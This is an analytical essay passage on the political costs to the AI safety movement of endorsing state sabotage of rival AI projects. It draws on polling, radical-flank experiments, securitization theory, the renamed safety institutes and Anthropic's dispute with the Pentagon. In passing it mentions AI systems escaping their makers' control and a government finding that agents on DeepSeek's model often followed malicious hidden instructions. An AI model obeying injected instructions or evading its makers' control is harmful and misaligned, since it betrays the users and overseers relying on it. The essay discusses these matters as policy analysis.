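The best-known objection to the CNAS report from an American watchdog group came from William Hartung, who analyzes arms policy at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit. He complained that the United States would be attacking over what China might later do with its data centers, an objection unrelated to surveillance. Guancha put his charge of recklessness in its headline.

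That objection applies to preventive strikes in general, including those that MAIM and the treaty rely on. Civil liberties lawyers have a similar worry when the state acts on a forecast of what people will do, because criminal law mostly punishes what they have done. Hartung was talking about a national security think tank and a Chinese lead in AGI, and didn't address the reply that stopping a project that might kill everyone is self-defense.

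### How much there is to lose

A supporter of sabotage could say that the movement can't lose allies it never had. That is mostly right for the leading ethics critics, whose opposition didn't depend on the essay about airstrikes on data centers. Gebru's dislike of effective altruism goes back more than ten years before the 2023 event, and the Stochastic Parrots statement was a response to the pause letter. The quarrel continues. On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 in May 2026, the sociologist Alex Hanna, who works with Gebru at DAIR, said of a forum on existential risk held by Senator Bernie Sanders that "the whole thing is mush." Hanna was frustrated that Sanders mentioned actual harms only in asides.

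But groups can cooperate without liking each other. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would have blocked rules on both algorithmic discrimination and catastrophic risk. Amba Kak, who helps run AI Now, testified against it in the House in May. Amodei argued against it in the *New York Times* in June, preferring a national transparency rule. In July the Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Kak and Amodei worked in parallel more than together, and many others opposed the ban, including state officials of both parties.

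The vote came four months after *Superintelligence Strategy* and three months after Khlaaf and Myers West's attack on "AI safety" proponents, yet the two camps still wanted the same result. That is evidence against any large, quick loss, but weaker evidence about slower harm, because opposing a bad bill requires little of anyone. Writing a bill together takes more trust, since each side has to believe that the other won't trade away its priorities at the last minute. An ethics group that sees the movement as a wing of the national security establishment would expect the movement to make that trade.

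The people most likely to change their minds are less prominent, such as civil rights staff who have never used the word TESCREAL and are deciding whether to work with a safety organization on a state bill. The two sides could agree on a good deal, including the transparency, accountability and labels for synthetic media that the Stochastic Parrots authors have demanded. No study has surveyed such people about sabotage, so how much of their support the movement would lose is a guess.

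The reply is weaker still for civil liberties groups, because the movement has no old feud with them and needs their help protecting whistleblowers. It relies on employees of AI companies to say when a model is dangerous or a safety promise has been broken, and in May 2025 senators introduced a bill to protect those who do. If foreign governments openly recruited insiders, companies would have an excuse to treat whistleblowers as suspects. An engineer who copies a document to warn the public looks, at first, the same as one who copies it for a foreign agency, and a company could cite MAIM as a reason to assume the worst.

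## The public

Most people will never read *Superintelligence Strategy* or the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, but their opinions matter to the AI safety movement because a ban on dangerous AI would last only as long as voters tolerated it. Public opinion also affects the people who would order a strike. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites an experiment in which senior politicians changed their views on international issues after seeing polling data, and another in which public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force.

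### Direct questions about a strike

No large poll seems to have measured whether people think their government should hack or bomb a foreign AI project. Two very small experiments come close. A LessWrong post, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, describes a pilot with 42 people from the forum's Telegram channel. About half of them imagined being president of the United States. Their advisers told them that a Chinese AI system was rapidly improving itself, that China would soon give the system control of its military, and that they should strike at once "using all available capabilities." About eight of them (38%) authorized the strike.

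The pilot mainly tested whether such a scenario makes people give up on cooperation. Those who read it were slightly more hopeful. For example, they put the chance of the two countries ever robustly pausing AI development together at 19%, compared with 13% in the control group. A combined test of four such estimates gave a p-value of 0.04, which is suggestive at best with groups this small.

A similar experiment on 40 people in the United States found no effect on attitudes to cooperation. But 90% of the conservatives authorized the strike, compared with 20% of the liberals. If half the sample read the scenario, as in the pilot, each percentage is based on about ten people. Liberals and conservatives agreed on much else. Their average agreement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI was above 6 on a seven-point scale.

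The scenario pushes people toward a strike. The advisers are unanimous, China is hiding something, no more intelligence will arrive in time, and the question leaves out retaliation and any milder option. Respondents must also assume that the danger is real. Their answers therefore give a rough idea of how many people would back a strike if they were already convinced, and most of the LessWrong readers still refused. The cost to the movement depends on what people would think of a safety researcher who recommended a strike, which the question doesn't measure.

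In a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that wants AI development to be more cautious, 50% of voters thought the United States should use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, according to TIME. Sabotage has a similar goal, but the question proposed safety restrictions as the means, and people who like restrictions may well dislike airstrikes. The poll is also more than two years old, and AI has changed enormously since then.

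### What people want once a rival is involved

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit founded by Eric Schmidt, asked 3,128 American adults about AI weapons. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 48% opposed developing them and 39% were in favor. When the pollsters added that another country was believed to be building such weapons, support rose to 53%, and strong support roughly doubled to 25%. Gallup reports that about four in ten thought an AI-enabled attack by a foreign government was very likely within 20 years, and another 44% thought it somewhat likely.

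That 14-point jump suggests that many Americans drop their objections to dangerous technology when a rival has it, but it doesn't show that they would support sabotage. The respondents were choosing whether their own country should build the same thing, which would be the kind of arms race MAIM is supposed to prevent.

Other polls give the same impression. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of leading the world in AI at least 6 out of 10, and 37% rated it 10. In the Reagan Foundation's *National Defense Survey* (2025), 71% agreed that peace is more likely when the American military is the world's strongest. People with these views would probably accept MAIM's threat against China but not its provision for China to threaten American data centers. If so, politicians who adopted MAIM would be tempted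 to keep only the threat against China.

Fear of AI doesn't reliably make people want restraint. A Politico poll from September 2026 found that 63% of Americans see a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Americans were split on whether to slow down if it meant falling behind other countries, and that Donald Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead.

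### The nine-country survey

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the largest recent study of public opinion on military AI, surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. The researchers published their hypotheses and methods before the polling company Ipsos collected the answers in January 2026.

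The survey covered six military uses of AI, three lethal and three nonlethal. In each set, the AI either advised humans, acted with a human in the loop, or acted alone. Support was higher for the nonlethal uses and fell as human control decreased. AI that kills with no human involved was the least popular use in every country.

The researchers then tested which attitudes predict support for the six uses overall:

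- Seeing AI as beneficial was the strongest predictor.
- Hawkishness, or general readiness to use military force, came second, independently of views about AI.
- A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for AI that kills on its own.
- Seeing AI as risky went with more support for military AI, although the researchers had predicted less.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people see military AI as a strategic necessity. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may conclude that their own side needs it. There are also more mundane explanations. For example, people who follow AI closely may see both more danger and more military value in it. The survey recorded attitudes at one moment, so it can't show whether making people more afraid would make them more supportive of military AI.

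If the researchers are right, the movement's main message, that AI is extremely dangerous, may lead some of the people who believe it to want their own military to have more AI, even without an endorsement of sabotage. Someone who already thinks this way would take such an endorsement as confirmation that the rival's AI is the one to worry about.

The study provides little direct evidence about attacks on AI projects because its questions covered AI as a weapon, not as a target. Bombing a data center requires no AI, so hawkishness would probably predict support for a strike better than views about AI would. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI, as were people in Britain and the United States who trusted the United States. Attitudes to sabotage therefore probably also depend on who would be attacking whom.

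A more recent American poll also found caution about deploying AI-controlled weapons. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 49% of 1,976 adults supported researching them without deployment, while 21% favored deploying them.

### Hacking is more popular than bombing

Another experiment bears on how a state would carry out sabotage. In January 2023, Allison and colleagues asked 1,046 American adults to judge hypothetical military strikes that varied in expected civilian deaths, chance of success and type of weapon. The survey used a conjoint design, which varies each feature randomly and independently so that researchers can estimate how much each one matters on its own.

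Expected civilian deaths mattered most, and effectiveness mattered too. But the type of weapon also mattered when deaths and effectiveness were the same. Cyberattacks were the most popular, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and finally nuclear weapons. People sometimes preferred a strike with a more acceptable weapon to one that would work better or kill fewer people.

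This is fairly good news for MAIM. Its milder steps are cyberattacks, which Americans seem to regard as clean. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want states to put data centers far from cities. That would reduce the deaths from a strike and so, on this evidence, make the public more willing to accept one. Greater public acceptance would make the threat more believable, but it would also remove one restraint on a president.

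A proposal should lose more public support if it becomes known for its last step and journalists summarize it as "bomb" rather than "hack." Journalists have an obvious reason to prefer "bomb." The powers that hacking relies on may also be less popular than hacking itself. In a poll by Demand Progress, which campaigns against government surveillance, only 12% of voters wanted Congress to renew certain surveillance powers without reforms.

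The experiment is a limited guide to public opinion on AI sabotage. It compared ways of carrying out a strike, so a preference for cyberattacks doesn't mean people want a strike at all. It is also an American study, and the Chinese public would judge an attack on Chinese laboratories quite differently.

Some people support an attack even if it would kill many civilians. Hot Air's *One-third of Americans would support a preemptive nuclear strike on North Korea* (2019) quotes a survey of 3,000 Americans by YouGov and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The survey described a North Korean test of a long-range missile and asked whether the United States should attack first. Most people said no, but many of those who said yes still supported an attack when it would be nuclear and would kill a million North Korean civilians. An average effect, such as the one in the conjoint experiment, can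 hide a large minority like this.

The war with Iran divided Americans by party. Verasight's *March 2026 Variety Survey* (2026) found that 64% of 3,846 Americans thought the war was not necessary. Among Republicans, 71% supported it, compared with 11% of Democrats. Some of that gap comes from who was president, and it might shrink or reverse under a Democrat. The same survey found that 90% of Americans wanted at least some government regulation of AI, a view that crosses party lines.

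Support for regulating AI is broad, but support for military action is often partisan. If people came to associate AI safety with bombing China, the movement could lose one party's voters without gaining many from the other, because the hawks it attracted might care more about winning than about safety. This may be the largest cost the polls point to, but it is an inference from separate surveys, and no one has tested it.

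### The radical flank effect

Extreme members of a movement can also change how people see its moderates. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect, a term Herbert Haines coined in the 1980s. Haines found that outside donors gave more money to moderate American civil rights groups in the 1960s as Black radicals became more prominent. Radicals can also hurt moderates by making the whole movement look bad.

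Two sets of experiments seem at first to disagree about which is more likely. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, three of them preregistered. Participants read about protests by animal rights, anti-abortion, anti-Trump and other groups. Some versions described more extreme actions, such as blocking a highway or vandalizing property. In all six experiments, participants supported the movement less when its protests were more extreme, and in five they also supported its cause less. These effects were largely independent of participants' prior views on the issue. The researchers attributed the lost support to people judging the actions immoral, which made them feel less connected to the protesters and identify with them less.

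Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, measured how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with a total of 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and a preregistered one on climate. Support for the moderate group rose when the other group used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence. Participants saw the moderate group as more reasonable by comparison, although its description stayed the same. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not raise support for the moderate group.

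The results are compatible because radicals lose support for themselves, while moderates in the same movement can gain some. An optimist could conclude that Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes makes the rest of the movement look sensible and its proposals, such as safety testing or a treaty with inspectors, sound mild.

This may not carry over to people who endorse violence by a state. The activists in the experiments acted themselves, whereas Yudkowsky and Hendrycks have only written about what governments should do. Their position is therefore more an agenda than a tactic, and in the second study only tactics helped the moderates. But the actions Yudkowsky and Hendrycks discuss are violent, and readers may react to that regardless of who would commit the violence. None of the experiments included a group that only endorsed violence, so we can't tell from them whether the effect carries over.

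People also judge state force differently from vandalism. Many Americans think their government is sometimes justified in bombing other countries, so a strike on China may provoke less moral disgust than Feinberg and colleagues found in their experiments, at least among hawks. But a war between two nuclear powers could kill the people reading about it, whereas vandalism does most of them no harm.

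The second study also told participants that there were two groups. Most people have never heard of any AI safety organization, and a headline about airstrikes may be the first thing they learn about the movement. If they don't already know of a moderate group, they have nothing to compare the radicals with, and suspicion is more likely to spread to the whole movement, much as *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden lowered Trump supporters' trust in scientists in general.

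Finally, the usual positions are partly reversed. MAIM's backers include Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, while many of the people who reject state violence are street protesters. Schmidt's name could make threats of sabotage look like ordinary policy and make the protesters seem extreme. Overall, the experiments give better reason to expect that endorsers will lose some support than that their colleagues will gain any.

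### How "consider" became "bomb"

The CNAS report shows how quickly a headline can present a study of an option as a demand for it. None of the report's nine recommendations calls for a strike. They include a scenario exercise, and some are much milder, such as balancing near-term and long-term investments in AI and offering other countries alternatives to Chinese technology.

Stokes did, however, discuss strikes, both in the body of the report and at the online event on September 3, 2026. At the event, Stokes argued that planning for strikes would help officials learn how the technology works, as an earlier generation had learned about nuclear weapons. Stokes also warned that bombing would "cross a major threshold" in relations with China.

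Wilkins covered the event in *Futurism* the next day, relying on the *South China Morning Post*'s report. The headline kept Stokes's qualification that it was "time to consider" strikes, but the opening paragraph dropped it and described the idea as being to "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens." A week later, the headline of Collins (2026) on the technology site TechRadar included the words *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* and presented them as what the former official "says." On the same day, WinFuture told German readers that the United States should bomb the data centers, and its introduction replaced AGI with superintelligent AI.

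The most careless version was written by AI. It appears in a monitor of reported harm from AI run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) turns the option into a "recommendation" that is "widely criticized as reckless." The monitor lists the report as an AI hazard, meaning an event that could plausibly lead to harm. According to a note on the page, the information doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

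Stokes had asked the government to study and rehearse a capability, which is a cautious form of the third degree on the five-degree scale in the first section. Readers of TechRadar and WinFuture got something close to the fifth, urging its use. This could happen without anyone lying, because headlines are short and "bomb data centers" is more interesting than "conduct a scenario exercise."

Readers who tried to check could end up just as confused. One forum commenter looked up the report, found no mention of bombing, and accused the press of inventing the quotations as propaganda. The commenter had probably read only the summary on the CNAS website, which doesn't mention strikes.

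The coverage also brought in the AI safety movement, which had nothing to do with the report. Wilkins noted that Stokes wasn't the first to suggest bombing, and quoted Yudkowsky's 2023 line about destroying a rogue data center by airstrike. The comparison left out the treaty that Yudkowsky wanted first. Three and a half years after the *Time* article, a journalist looking for a precedent for attacking data centers still found one in the movement. So an endorsement can hurt the movement each time someone else proposes a strike, even for very different reasons.

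This is a record of what journalists wrote, and nobody has measured what their readers came to believe. Still, the uncomfortable lesson for Hendrycks and his co-authors is that anyone who publishes a list of options that includes bombing should expect to be known for the bombing. Their paper calls kinetic strikes probably unnecessary, and Stokes called them the most dangerous option, but such warnings don't fit in a headline.

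### Violence at home

Threats against AI companies have forced safety groups to explain what they think of violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in its San Francisco offices to stay inside after a threat from a man who had been involved with Stop AI, a small group known for blocking the company's doors. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. It said it had expelled him and warned the police that he might be a danger to AI developers, and it disavowed his actions. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. The police arrested a 20-year-old man who had posted in the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause in AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack.

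Stop AI's answer was more persuasive than a statement alone would have been, because the group went to the police about one of its own founders. Doing so was embarrassing, and a group that secretly approved of violence would have been much less likely to do it. In the credibility model, listeners change their beliefs in response to this kind of act.

Yudkowsky can consistently want governments to enforce a ban by force and want private citizens to leave AI companies alone. Most people think the police may break down a door and a neighbor may not, and they see no hypocrisy in this. A treaty could give strikes some of the features that make police force acceptable, including public rules, a warning, and a decision by someone the public can hold to account.

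The argument for state strikes can lead people to support private violence, which its proponents don't want. Yudkowsky argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, so states should risk even a nuclear exchange to prevent it. Someone who accepts this, and who also thinks no government will act in time, might ask why only governments may use force. One reply is that private attacks wouldn't work, because they would turn the public against the movement and leave the companies intact. That is true, but as the only objection it would sound merely tactical to outsiders. The better reply is that no private person has the right to use violence to impose their own estimate of the danger on everyone else.

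That second reply is harder to make for somebody who also wants states to attack countries that never signed the treaty. An attacking state would impose its own estimate of the danger on people who can't vote in its elections. A defender can say that governments at least have laws, courts and elections of their own, and that nobody else can stop a foreign project. That is a fair answer, but it takes a paragraph to explain, and an opponent can make the position look inconsistent just by quoting "airstrike" next to "we condemn all violence."

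Hendrycks and his co-authors list extorting employees, which means threatening them, as one way a state could sabotage a rival's AI project under MAIM. They are describing what spies could do, but an organization that backs the strategy and condemns threats against OpenAI's staff should expect someone to ask whether it would also condemn such threats from a foreign government.

No poll or experiment has tested whether endorsing state force makes a condemnation of private violence less believable, so it is unknown how many people would hold such an endorsement against the movement. It probably matters little most of the time and a great deal in the days after an attack, when reporters go through what the movement has published about force. Groups that have never endorsed strikes have an easier time then, as long as reporters can tell them apart from groups that have.

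## Who steers once safety goals are tied to national dominance

The costs described so far come from audiences who dislike an endorsement of sabotage. A government might instead welcome the endorsement and build the sabotage program that some people in the movement asked for. Those people would then have to worry about how officials use it.

### How the movement would lose control

Officials who want new powers or funding need a reason that legislators and the public will accept. The claim that a foreign project could kill everyone is about as strong a reason as they could give, and it is more persuasive coming from independent researchers than from the agency that wants the money. By endorsing sabotage, the AI safety movement would give officials both a threat to cite and a justification for acting on it.

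An agency would then hire hackers, collect undisclosed software flaws and recruit informants in foreign laboratories. All of these would work against safe projects as well as dangerous ones. A hacker who can corrupt a training run in Shanghai can do it whether the system is about to escape its makers' control or is merely better than American ones.

The agency would also choose the targets, mostly in secret, because its evidence would come from intercepted messages and informants it can't expose. Researchers in the movement couldn't check that evidence. A few might get security clearances and see some of it, but they couldn't tell anyone what they had seen.

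At that point the movement would have no legal say in the program. It could withdraw its support, but by then the program would have staff, contractors and supporters in Congress, and officials could keep quoting the original endorsement. Something similar happened after Congress passed a law in September 2001 authorizing force against those responsible for that month's attacks and anyone who harbored them. Presidents of both parties later relied on it to fight al-Shabaab in Somalia, a group that formed years after the attacks. Some legislators who had voted for the law objected, but it stayed in force.

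This is an argument about incentives, and good rules could interrupt the process at several points. Congress could define which projects count as dangerous, or require a judge's approval. MAIM itself would rule out some secrecy, because Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to spell out their escalation ladders in advance. But a government would most often use the covert steps at the bottom of the ladder, which are the hardest for outsiders to supervise.

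### Securitization

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde call the start of this process securitization. Somebody presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, and an audience accepts that the threat justifies measures outside normal politics, such as secrecy or force. If the audience isn't persuaded, the attempt has failed. On this view, an issue becomes a security matter partly because speakers present it as one. Drugs, for example, were a matter for doctors and police until politicians declared war on them.

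Buzan and his colleagues call the thing under threat the referent object. They thought that states and nations fill this role more easily than humanity as a whole, because people readily think of themselves as a nation with rivals. The AI safety movement mostly warns of threats to humanity, but an official who hears the warning works for one country and may pass it on as a warning that China's AI threatens America.

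The other claim is that some people have more authority than others to speak about security. An AI researcher can raise the alarm as well as anybody, but once people accept that an issue is about national survival, they look to generals, intelligence chiefs and presidents to decide what it requires. By persuading them, the researcher hands over the decision. Partly for this reason, Buzan and his colleagues usually preferred to move issues back into ordinary politics.

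The theory can't be used to determine whether a threat is real, and some real threats, such as an asteroid on course for Earth, would deserve emergency measures. Critics such as Thierry Balzacq also think it puts too much weight on words and too little on circumstances and institutions. A government with a large cyber command and a rival across the Pacific might treat AI as a security matter whatever the movement said. If so, the movement's endorsement has less effect than the theory suggests, and the movement gains less in return for the trust it loses.

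### Four projects

Suppose a government can stop AI projects and follows one of two rules. Under a safety rule, it stops any project likely to lose control of a powerful AI, no matter who owns the project. Under a dominance rule, it stops any project that threatens its own country's lead. The table shows what each rule implies for four projects.

| Project | Safety rule | Dominance rule |
|---|---|---|
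| Dangerous rival close to the lead | Stop | Stop |
| Careful rival close to the lead | Leave alone | Stop |
| Dangerous rival far behind | Stop | Leave alone |
| Dangerous project at home | Stop | Leave alone |

A safety advocate and a hawk would agree on sabotaging a rival only if it is both dangerous and close to the lead. A rival far behind can still be dangerous if its system is already powerful enough to do great harm and its owners are careless. But discussions usually focus on dangerous rivals close to the lead, so the two can talk at length without finding out that they disagree about other cases.

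A strike on that project would give outsiders no evidence about which rule the government follows. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that it followed the safety rule should still think so afterwards. The government's response to a dangerous project at home would be much more informative. Suppose a government that cares about safety would restrain such a project 80% of the time, and a government that cares about dominance would do so 10% of the time. If the government does nothing, the chance that it is following the safety rule falls from 50% to about 18%. These numbers are invented, like those in the credibility model, but the general point doesn't depend on them. How a government treats its own companies is good evidence of what its sabotage program is for.

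A careful rival creates a different problem, because a government that wants to stop it to protect its own lead has a strong incentive to call it dangerous, and the evidence either way is secret. To outsiders, the sabotage would look like another strike on a dangerous project. The movement's language would make the mislabeling easier, since the public would already have heard from scientists that such projects are dangerous.

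Real governments mix the two aims, and some leaders sincerely fear both loss of control and China. The movement's own proposals don't fit the table neatly either. Yudkowsky and Soares would stop all four projects, because they think nobody yet knows how to be careful enough. MAIM would make any state that bids for superintelligence a target, even a careful one, and it relies on foreign saboteurs to deal with a dangerous project at home. An American program that adopted MAIM's threat of sabotage without accepting the same threat against its own projects would be close to the dominance rule.

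### What became of the safety institutes

No government has publicly run a program to sabotage rival AI projects, so the evidence has to come from milder cases in which governments took up the movement's concerns. The most direct examples are the institutes that Britain and the United States set up after the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. People from the movement had argued for such institutes and went to work in them. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, became the American institute's head of AI safety.

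In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That week the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, explained the difference in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). Safety covers harm in general, including harm from a faulty machine, whereas security usually implies an attacker. The institute's new description concentrated on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and explicitly dropped bias and freedom of speech. The center feared that the institute would neglect accidents, and compared this to worrying about who flies an airplane but not about whether the airplane is safe.

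In Britain that fear has mostly proved wrong. The institute went on studying whether people can keep control of AI systems, and in July 2025 it announced a fund of about £15 million for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. It also set up a team on criminal misuse with the interior ministry. The safety movement kept most of its agenda. The institute mainly gave up the subject that matters to AI ethics researchers, with whom the movement might have worked.

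The American institute changed more. In March 2025 *WIRED* reported that NIST, which housed it, had sent outside scientists working with the institute a new agreement that dropped "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them and asked them to prioritize reducing ideological bias. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." Its new duties included comparing American AI with that of adversaries and opposing burdensome foreign regulation. It kept its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

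The center's report on the Chinese company DeepSeek, released at the end of September 2025, served both safety and the goal of national dominance. The center found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing. A safety institute would want to publish that finding. Lutnick's summary was that "American AI dominates." The center also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic that year to find security flaws in their products, but that work was voluntary and the center had no power to stop anything.

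Britain renamed its AI safety institute because it wanted closer ties with AI companies and economic growth, and the United States renamed its own because a new president had different views. Neither did so because anyone had endorsed sabotage, which makes the cases more useful as a test of who steers. The movement had supplied the idea, the expertise and some of the staff, and officials in both countries still changed the institutes' purpose with an announcement.

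### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had more to bargain with than any research institute. American defense and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out what happened next in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

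In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks a target and attacks it by itself. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

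The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called the concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would "never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilizing industry, to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin observed that the first threat treats the company as a danger to national security, while the second treats it as essential.

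Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He accused it of hiding behind the "rhetoric of 'effective altruism,'" the philanthropic movement that overlaps with AI safety, to "seize veto power" over military operations. Anthropic's association with the safety movement had helped it win trust elsewhere, but Hegseth made that association part of his accusation.

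Two courts then disagreed about the punishment. In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion under a different law, by two votes to one. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused a contract term the department thought essential, not because of its views on regulation. The law behind this exclusion defines a supply chain risk partly as the risk that someone "may sabotage" a system. The majority quoted Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

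In the spring, the appeals court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In its September opinion, the majority wrote that weighing such risks against each other is a job for the president and the defense secretary, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant one, since it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

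Even a complete victory in court wouldn't give Anthropic a say in what the military does. The law may protect a supplier from punishment for its views, but Lin, who ruled for the company on nearly everything, wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI suppliers. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

Before the dispute, the military version of Anthropic's policy permitted offensive cyber operations, and neither of the company's two firm limits covered sabotage, even though it was founded on concern about AI safety. Officers could therefore have used Claude to plan an attack on a foreign AI laboratory without breaking the policy, and Anthropic would probably never have known. The Northern District of California found it undisputed that the limits were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military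 used Claude. There is no evidence that officers used Claude to plan such an attack.

Asking questions was risky too. An Anthropic executive had asked a military software supplier about the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use, and Lin found no sign that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, still included the question in his four-page memo justifying the exclusion. A safety researcher who helped design a sabotage program and later asked which project it had hit would have far weaker standing than this executive.

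Anthropic had some leverage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. When Anthropic announced a powerful cybersecurity model called Mythos in April, the White House discussed working together on it, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Former service secretaries, employees of OpenAI and Google, and the American Civil Liberties Union filed briefs supporting the company. Anthropic could afford to say no, though it puts the lost business at billions of dollars.

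Anthropic could refuse to renew its contract, and the Pentagon then had to find another supplier. The AI safety movement could not do the same, because it has no product to withhold. Once officials have heard its argument for sabotage, they can keep using it without the movement's agreement.

The Pentagon and Anthropic both wanted AI they could control, but they meant different things by control. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a June memorandum that orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and ensure their systems are "robust, steerable, controllable." Alignment researchers use the same words. A model that always obeys its commander would satisfy the memorandum, but it would also be the ideal tool for the surveillance that Anthropic refused to support. Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint that the military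 has borrowed the language of safety is strongest here.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump created a federal task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump said its aim is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

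People in the AI safety movement use "superintelligence" for a future system that they think nobody should build without knowing how to control it, but Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general and wants America to lead the world in it. Anyone who now tells an American audience that the government must act on superintelligence may appear to support the president's program.

The stated aim fits the dominance rule. A task force meant to keep America ahead has a reason to worry about a careful Chinese project, but that aim gives it no reason to worry about a careless one far behind. Still, the aim comes from a sentence on social media, not a targeting policy. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) reports that Trump gave the group no specific powers and described no oversight. The group is also supposed to consult public interest groups, which could include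 safety organizations, and to work alongside a voluntary accord in which AI companies agreed to police themselves. There is no sign that it plans sabotage. But if the government did decide to disrupt foreign AI projects, an intelligence director who already coordinates AI policy would be an obvious person to put in charge.

### Stopping a project and stealing it

The CNAS report has the same ambiguity. It recommends rehearsing how to stop China's AGI, and its next recommendation is to prepare to steal it.

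Recommending both sabotage and theft of Chinese AI systems would seem strange to someone who mainly fears loss of control. If a Chinese system is likely to escape its makers, an American copy gives it a second place to escape from. The two recommendations make sense together if the main concern is that China has the system. Sabotage would then keep China from getting ahead, and theft would let the United States catch up if sabotage failed.

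CNAS never presented the report as a plan for AI safety, so this isn't a mistake on its part. Other recommendations in the report, such as talks with China about AGI, could help prevent accidents. American scientists might also study a stolen system to learn how to control it or defend against it, but a state that stole a powerful AI from its main rival would be under great pressure to use it.

Copying a rival's model and sabotaging it also require the same access. A spy who can get into a laboratory's computers can do either, and the agency in charge decides which. An agency that wants its country to lead will be tempted to copy, because sabotage gives it no model to use. Safety advocates who ask the agency to gain that access cannot make it choose sabotage.

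### The atomic scientists

Scientists have been in this position before. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb and asking the government to support uranium research. The fear was reasonable, since German scientists had discovered nuclear fission the previous December. Two refugees in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a similar warning in 1940, and by late 1942 the US Army was running an enormous bomb project.

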